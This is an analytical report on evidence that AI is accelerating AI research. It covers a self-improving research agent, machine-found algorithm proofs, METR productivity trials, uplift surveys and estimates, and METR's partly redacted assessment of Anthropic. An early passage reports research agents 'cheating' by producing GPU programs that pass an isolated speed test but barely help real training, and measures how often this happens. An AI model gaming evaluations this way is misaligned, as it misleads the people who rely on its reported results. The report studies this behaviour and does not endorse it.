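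The useful changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its best program so far, and could spend its whole budget refining one approach. The new one keeps several strategies going, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best program. It also gives the language model a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history. On two of the benchmarks this made prompts about 50 times shorter, which leaves money for more attempts. One accepted change was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a program that had scored high by luck, but a replay of the runs showed that it had never altered a choice.

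The new agent also cheated less, although nobody had selected for that. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often a GPU program did well on an isolated speed test but gave little benefit in real training. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With only 38 test cases, the lead over the human-built agent was three cases.

Weco calls the whole loop recursive self-improvement, but the human-built agent did all the rewriting during the eight-day run, so no improvement sped up the next one. Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" to check whether one could. They put the inner agent, as it stood after its fifth accepted rewrite, in charge of the outer loop for 50 steps and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each agent had three runs from the same starting point.

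The average final grades were 0.780 with the self-improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The self-improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that difference is real. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and say that enough runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive. An agent has improved a research agent beyond the version that people had tuned, but there is no good evidence yet that the improved agent is better at making such improvements.

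### New algorithms with proofs

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models found new algorithms for two of the most basic operations in computing and proved that nobody can do substantially better. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and a proof that 9/4 is the limit in November. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that several mathematicians have since derived the faster method in their own ways. The exponent also has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) confirmed it with two separate checkers.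 The new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, needs about N√(log N) operations for N samples, while the standard method since 1965 has used about N log N.

These results are strong evidence that models can have deep and original ideas. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, examined a related OpenAI algorithm that beats one he had helped to invent. He concluded that a machine now solves hard mathematical problems "far better than any human". Mathematicians had posed the two main questions long before, though, so the results are weaker evidence that models can choose what to work on. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the matrix paper even contained an important result about checking a list for duplicates that nobody at OpenAI had noticed until two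 outside mathematicians pointed it out.

Neither result will make training noticeably cheaper. Both concern the number of arithmetic steps for very large inputs and ignore the time a chip spends moving data. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that for a million samples, the new Fourier method could save a factor of four or five at most, and that hidden constants may cancel that saving. AlphaEvolve's modest rearrangement of a kernel has done more to reduce training costs.

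### Why training methods are harder to check

Once a checker accepts a proof, the theorem holds for every size of input, including sizes that no computer will ever handle. The check also takes little computing power. A blogger rebuilt the Fourier proof on a single Apple computer in about four hours. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but the statement is short. The value of the check became clear in October, when OpenAI found a sign error and withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

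No such check exists for a new training method. Any claim that an optimizer works better applies only to certain data, model sizes and budgets, and the evidence is noisy measurements at the sizes researchers could afford to test. As with the speedrun's tricks, a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one, and even a large training run is conclusive only for models like the one it trained.

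Repeated attempts also affect proofs and training experiments differently. A proof that passes the check is equally sound whether it was the model's first attempt or its thousandth. But when a model tests enough changes to a training program, a lucky measurement can look like progress, as GPT-5's did in METR's speedrun experiment. In AIDE², a lucky result can also harm later work, because the winning rewrite becomes the starting point for all later ones. A company can therefore have thousands of agents attempt a theorem and trust any proof that passes the check, but if the agents are looking for a better pretraining method, it needs more experiments to separate the good ideas from the lucky ones.

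Kernels resemble proofs in that their output is easy to verify, and their speed takes only moments to measure. That probably explains why a kernel was among the first machine discoveries used to train a frontier model. The mathematical results make it much harder to argue that models lack the creativity for algorithmic research. They are weaker evidence that models can quickly improve pretraining, where feedback is slow, noisy and expensive.

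### Successes without a count of failures

A single success shows that something is possible, however many failures go unpublished, but it doesn't show how often it happens or what it costs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had solved ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If it spent $2,000 on each of 200 problems to solve those ten, each solution cost $40,000.

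People also choose which results to show. OpenAI says that people picked some of its answers to First Proof, an earlier mathematics challenge, as the best of a few attempts. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer of automated research systems can submit dozens of papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. This selection hides the work that people put into finding the successful papers, though it doesn't make those papers any worse.

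Some reports include the failures. On a set of open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. In its best run, AIDE² produced seven accepted rewrites from 99 proposals, or about one in 14. Two other complete runs produced only two and four, so the best run alone would have overstated what to expect from another. These counts also leave out some of the resources used, such as the time people spent choosing the tasks and writing the programs that score them.

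## Trials and surveys of researchers who work with AI

AI can speed up algorithmic progress without replacing researchers. If a model lets the same person test twice as many good ideas in a year, better methods arrive sooner, even though a human still chooses the questions. An uplift of 2 means AI helps a researcher as much as working twice as fast at every part of the job would. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can do the same research both with and without AI and come to it fresh each time.

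### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

One way around this is to randomize when people may use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this for METR with 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real bugs and feature requests and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the programmers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

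Over 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, the trial estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Using AI increased the time programmers took to complete their work by an estimated 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

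Earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and AI can raise both without more work getting done. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining each task before random assignment, so nobody could look faster by splitting one change into three.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI researchers today. These programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, so their knowledge of the code gave them a large advantage over the model. A researcher who writes an experiment from scratch has much less of that advantage. The models also dated from early 2025. The more lasting result is the gap between how fast the programmers thought they were and how fast they were, because much of the later evidence on uplift consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

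### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

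METR considers both estimates too low, because the data left out the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each, with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI almost doubles the developer's speed. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial shows no effect.

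The data give some support to this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But 12% is still small, and nobody knows how much more AI would have helped with the tasks that never entered the trial. The first trial also had this problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

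METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some didn't finish all the tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could no longer tell how many hours they had spent on each task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the speedup.

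### Comparing a new model with an older one

In METR's next study, all participants used AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November 2026, gave everyone the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active human time, which excludes time spent away while an agent works. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 8/4.4, or about 1.8.

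This trial is the closest of these to algorithmic research because its task resembles the speedrun. The fixed task also prevents people from choosing work that suits their tools. But the 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, and the pilot had no group working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead slowed them as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's programmers, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast.

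The figure also measures time saved, which can be large when the difference in results is small. Optimization usually gets harder as it goes on. If both groups had made most of their progress by the fourth hour, a slightly better script would put Fable 5 users hours ahead. A company that cares about the script's final speed would then gain less than 1.8 suggests.

An accidental experiment in ordinary programming work found almost no difference between models. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of the affected developers went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports Harvard researcher Yining Hua's finding that these developers merged finished work into their projects at nearly the same rate as before. Five upgrades to newer models in 2026 also brought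 no reliable increase, although first adopting a coding agent had brought a large one.

The two findings can both be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the gap for these developers was smaller than the one METR measured. Merging also depends on other people's reviews and on deciding what to build, which a better model may not speed up. METR's participants didn't have to wait for colleagues or choose the goal.

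### What staff say about their own productivity

AI companies have mostly relied on asking their employees. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that its heaviest users estimated a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by wunan, suspected that these figures were inflated. The median estimate rose to about 4 in March 2026, a figure Anthropic published with the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

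It is not clear what a fourfold uplift means. One straightforward reading, from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring. Redwood Research doubts that this is true, and would radically shorten its forecasts for AI if it were.

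Employees may have meant something less dramatic. In a note on task substitution, METR separates uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Any of these would be an honest answer to a question about productivity. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a ten-hour analysis in five hours, then spends one more hour having AI build a diagram of the project that would have taken 20 hours by hand but is worth only about as much as an hour of ordinary work. Uplift on the old task is 2. Uplift across both tasks is 5, because 30 hours of manual work took six. Uplift in value is about 1.8, because the six hours produced work worth about 11 ordinary hours.

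The same difficulty affects a cheaper method that METR tried in February 2026. METR used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of agent sessions by seven staff members, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. It divided these estimates by the time people actually spent and got time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. These figures are better understood as an upper limit on productivity gains, because they cover only work done with an agent and count the full estimated savings on tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

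When METR asked 349 technical workers in 2026 how much AI had changed the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR warned that even these might be too high. In the first trial, programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce Anthropic's figure of 4 to about 2.7. Anthropic's staff may misjudge by a different amount, though, because they have much more practice with these tools.

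Surveys are no more trustworthy when a company uses them to argue that AI is doing little. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited a staff survey about the model. In a review published in May, METR called the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

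### What eight times as much code implies

A company's code records do not depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second. Coding is only part of research, so estimating the increase in research requires assumptions about the rest of the job.

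The simplest assumption is that every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. Suppose a project takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of reading, planning, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, an uplift of about 1.8. If coding becomes instant, the other 20 hours remain and the uplift is 2. In general, if coding took a share β of the project's original time, the uplift cannot exceed 1/(1 − β).

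With a fixed mix, though, the amount of code can also at most double, because each finished project contains the same amount. Anthropic's rose eightfold, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Coding might have taken seven eighths of the time before AI, which seems too high. Researchers might now benefit from putting more code into each project. Or much of the new code might be worth less than the old.

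Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, follows the second possibility in an analysis that he presents as his own opinion and with which some of his colleagues disagree. He starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which research output is

Y = C^β × O^(1−β),

where C is the amount of code and O the amount of other work. More code always helps, but each further increase helps less. If code grows by a factor M and other work stays the same, output grows by M^β. With β at one half, eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83.

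This formula fixes how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas formula and 0 for a fixed mix, and whenever it is below 1 the scarcer input holds back the whole. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation for other values. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time as well as possible, the uplift U and the growth in code M are

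U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Setting M to 8 and β to one half gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and the time they save goes into other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same volume. Kwa shows that near σ = 1 the two effects cancel exactly when M is e², about 7.4, which is close to 8. He considers σ below 0.5 implausible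 because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets β at one half because that is roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. The uplift is below 2 for any share less than a third.

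### How much the extra code is worth

The calculation also treats a line written in 2026 as equal to one written in 2023. Kwa relaxes this assumption by supposing that AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code. If researchers had divided their coding time equally between the two, they would now be writing low-stakes code about 23 times as fast with AI and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift then falls to 2.49, with a range of 2.33 to 2.66 for other divisions Kwa considers plausible.

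AI-written code may also be longer than human-written code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and Kwa's range to 1.84–2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of the code when the volume was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

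Some of the code may hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents work and a complete rework of a project's statistics for one check. Redwood Research had argued earlier that even if AI wrote 90% of the code at a company, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because so much of that code would have little value. A reader objected that good companies still hold developers responsible for the quality of what they merge. The objection is reasonable for bad code, but a well-written tool that nobody needed would still pass review.

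These corrections multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7 and the uplift to about 1.6. Kwa thinks such large corrections are unlikely and puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5, partly because he assumed that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

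Scientists use AI for more than code. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied the messages of 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use. Message counts don't show how much time the scientists saved, but it is probably too pessimistic to assume that AI didn't help them at all.

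Outside the AI companies, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, code growing 2.8 times while output grows 1.3 times corresponds to a β of about 0.25, half the value that Kwa uses. With that β, eight times as much code would give an uplift of 1.7. The comparison is loose, because 180% is the top of a range and a software release is not a research result. Still, it shows that output can lag far behind code when people have to decide what to build, test it and agree that it is ready.

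Researcher uplift, even if measured correctly, overstates the speed-up of a whole company, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed-up in research equals researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate would then be compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the effect of AI on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

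## The pace of progress measured inside AI companies

Anthropic described a larger effect in August 2026 than it had in April. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Outsiders could not check this because they could see neither the newest models nor Anthropic's records of training them.

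From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

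AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower finding concerns scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely those scores reflect what models can do in ordinary work.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can rarely show a trend over several years, because early models get almost everything wrong and a few years later the best models get almost everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI.

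The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI describes it for a related index of mathematical ability, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the results. The capabilities index works much the same way, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if the models took different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link the two sets. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

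On Anthropic's version, Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 172.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 174.5, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). An unreleased model that METR calls Model 4 scores 178.6. It finished training in September or October.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other defensible analyses give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

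Even if the 1.9 figure were reliable, it would show only that progress is faster than it used to be. A straight line with a steeper slope means that a company is progressing at a higher but constant rate. Software-only acceleration would require the slope to keep getting steeper.

The scale is also least reliable at the top, because the strongest models answer most of the questions correctly. In the formula, a small gain in ability raises p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when a model gets half the questions right and 0.0475 when it gets 95% right. An error of one percentage point in the score therefore distorts estimated ability more than five times as much at 95% as at 50%. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. This saturation most affects the recent models, on which the estimate depends.

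### A smaller change across the whole field

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its improvement since then. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the field as a whole look more advanced than it was.

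Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while, partly by adopting methods others have already found. Before METR's assessment, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised this possibility, along with a fluke and a one-off rise in training compute. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's position was changing quickly, with its revenue growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. If catching up explains much of the difference, 1.4 is a better guide than 1.9 to how fast the frontier is moving.

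### A jump or a steeper slope

Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year. If one unusually good model adds another 10 points at once, the index rises by 20 that year, just as it would if the underlying rate had doubled. Only later years distinguish the two cases, because the index goes back to gaining 10 points a year after a one-time jump but keeps gaining 20 if the rate has doubled.

Anthropic's released models alone could reasonably be read as showing a one-time jump. Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, scored well above the earlier trend, and progress before and after it could pass for the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a valid reading of the public data but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. METR's data included three unreleased models from 2026, which finished training in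 July, in August or September, and in September or October. With these models included, the index kept rising at the faster rate. Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of about 1.7 with an earlier model, and adding recent models raised the estimate to 1.9.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR dated these models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees. This is a sensible choice because it works for models that the company never released, and because delays before public release could otherwise distort the trend.

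Results from the unreleased models suggest that a lasting change in the pace of progress is more likely than a single jump. But there are only three of these models, they span about four months, and the last scores highest on benchmarks with few hard questions left. Results from another year of models would be much better evidence than further analysis of these three.

### From faster to faster because of AI

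METR had Anthropic's internal compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and that steady growth is part of what produced the old slope, so compute could have made the slope steeper only by growing faster.

Other changes could have improved the models, including better training methods, more data and more thinking time on each question. People could have produced these improvements with little help from AI, especially if they had more colleagues or more chips for experiments. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It also thinks progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

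METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic is now improving its models exactly twice as fast as before, the other 20% of the increase means that without AI it would be improving them 1.2 times as fast as before. Its current rate would then be 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times what it would be without AI.

METR says the 80% figure is substantially uncertain. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So if AI is causing most of the acceleration, it is mainly by making researchers more productive.

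### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted it. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

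Outsiders can assess only one of METR's two main conclusions. They can see the AECI scores and argue about the slope, but they cannot evaluate the claim that AI is responsible, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year, but the analysis behind that conclusion is missing too.

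The missing evidence might not resolve the question even if readers could see it. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty about the data.

There are some reasons to trust METR's conclusion. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens for its data analysis, and it criticised the redactions while acknowledging that it could lose future access for doing so. Its conclusion also seems to have surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb Kwa used to convert researcher uplift into faster research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

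METR's access also had limits. It neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

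### Just under two, or about two

METR's access also let it compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

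Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters more than it normally would. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the July version of the threshold, which requires Anthropic's overall progress to be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI doing the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

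In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks the company has already met it.

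### Cotra's tenfold estimate

Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by far more, perhaps ten times. Progress speeds up less than the researchers do because they still have to wait for experiments.

Her argument begins with effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If better algorithms supplied a share s of the old growth, and training compute keeps growing as before, then making the total grow A times as fast requires algorithmic progress to become

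x = 1 + (A − 1)/s

times as fast. For a doubling, x is 3 if algorithms supplied half of the old growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

She then assumes that research output follows a Cobb–Douglas formula in which researchers' work and experiment compute have equal weight. If the supply of experiment compute grows as before, output rises with the square root of the work, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.

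The last step brings her estimate to about ten. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster, so the uplift must keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. These reports are weak evidence, because the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

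Squaring makes the estimate very sensitive to how much AI has accelerated progress. The following figures apply her first two steps to other values, assuming that algorithms supplied half of the old growth:

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (METR's estimate for all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
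| 1.8 (a doubling, with 80% of the increase from AI) | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 5 | 25 |

The low end is close to the uplift of 2.83 that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code. By Greenblatt's rule, that uplift would make total progress about 1.4 times as fast if algorithms account for half of that progress. Kwa's figure covers only coding agents in the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra's covers every use of AI in the autumn, when staff had stronger models. Some of the difference between 2.83 and 10 may therefore be real growth in uplift over those months.

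Even so, a jump that large in so short a time would be remarkable, and earlier in the year Redwood Research had doubted even a fourfold uplift. Cotra's calculation helps work out what METR's finding would imply, but it isn't separate evidence for the finding because it assumes the acceleration.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

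The 88% figure doesn't show whether AI makes Google's programmers much faster. If people spent as long as before on that 88% of changes and no time on the other 12%, they could produce about 1.14 times as much code in the same hours (1/0.88). If steering a change took a tenth of the time that writing it used to take, they could produce more than eleven times as much. Anthropic also relies on people for the most important parts of model training, so continued human involvement doesn't distinguish the two companies.

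The indices disagree more directly, but each company compares its models with its own earlier ones, on benchmarks it chose. A model above the trend also means something different at each company. Google had one such score, which extra compute could explain. Anthropic had several in a row, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

In an interview that appeared on 29 November, a senior figure at Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International (2026) reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, using the term loosely for AI that helps build its successors. The remark seems to contradict the October report, but both could be true if new ideas keep getting harder to find, because AI might then do a large share of the research while progress only keeps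 its old pace. Google's position could also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

The difference between the companies may well be real. If Anthropic had sped up and Google had not, an index covering all developers would probably show a speed-up somewhere between the two, and METR's 1.4 lies between 1 and 1.9. But that result is equally compatible with the distortions METR suggested, so it doesn't settle the question. The quality of the two investigations doesn't settle it either, because an outside team examined Anthropic but could not publish its best evidence, while Google reported on itself.

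AI companies would be easier to compare if they used the same measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first would be easier to compare with Google's 88% if both companies counted the same kind of work. But neither figure would measure speed, since a company can hand most of its research to AI without progressing faster.

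OpenAI uses yet another baseline, the pace of progress in 2024. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out when the company considers a model dangerous, defines the most serious level of self-improvement partly by elapsed time. A model reaches that level if it makes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and if that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic compares against the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. The same speed-up could therefore look larger at one company than at the other because their baselines differ.

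### What public data can confirm

Epoch AI has looked for acceleration using only published results. In April 2026 it examined four measures: its capabilities index, METR's time horizons, the index of mathematical ability, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Then it checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. This guards against favoring a flexible curve that fits the past well only because it follows the noise.

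Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not trained for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

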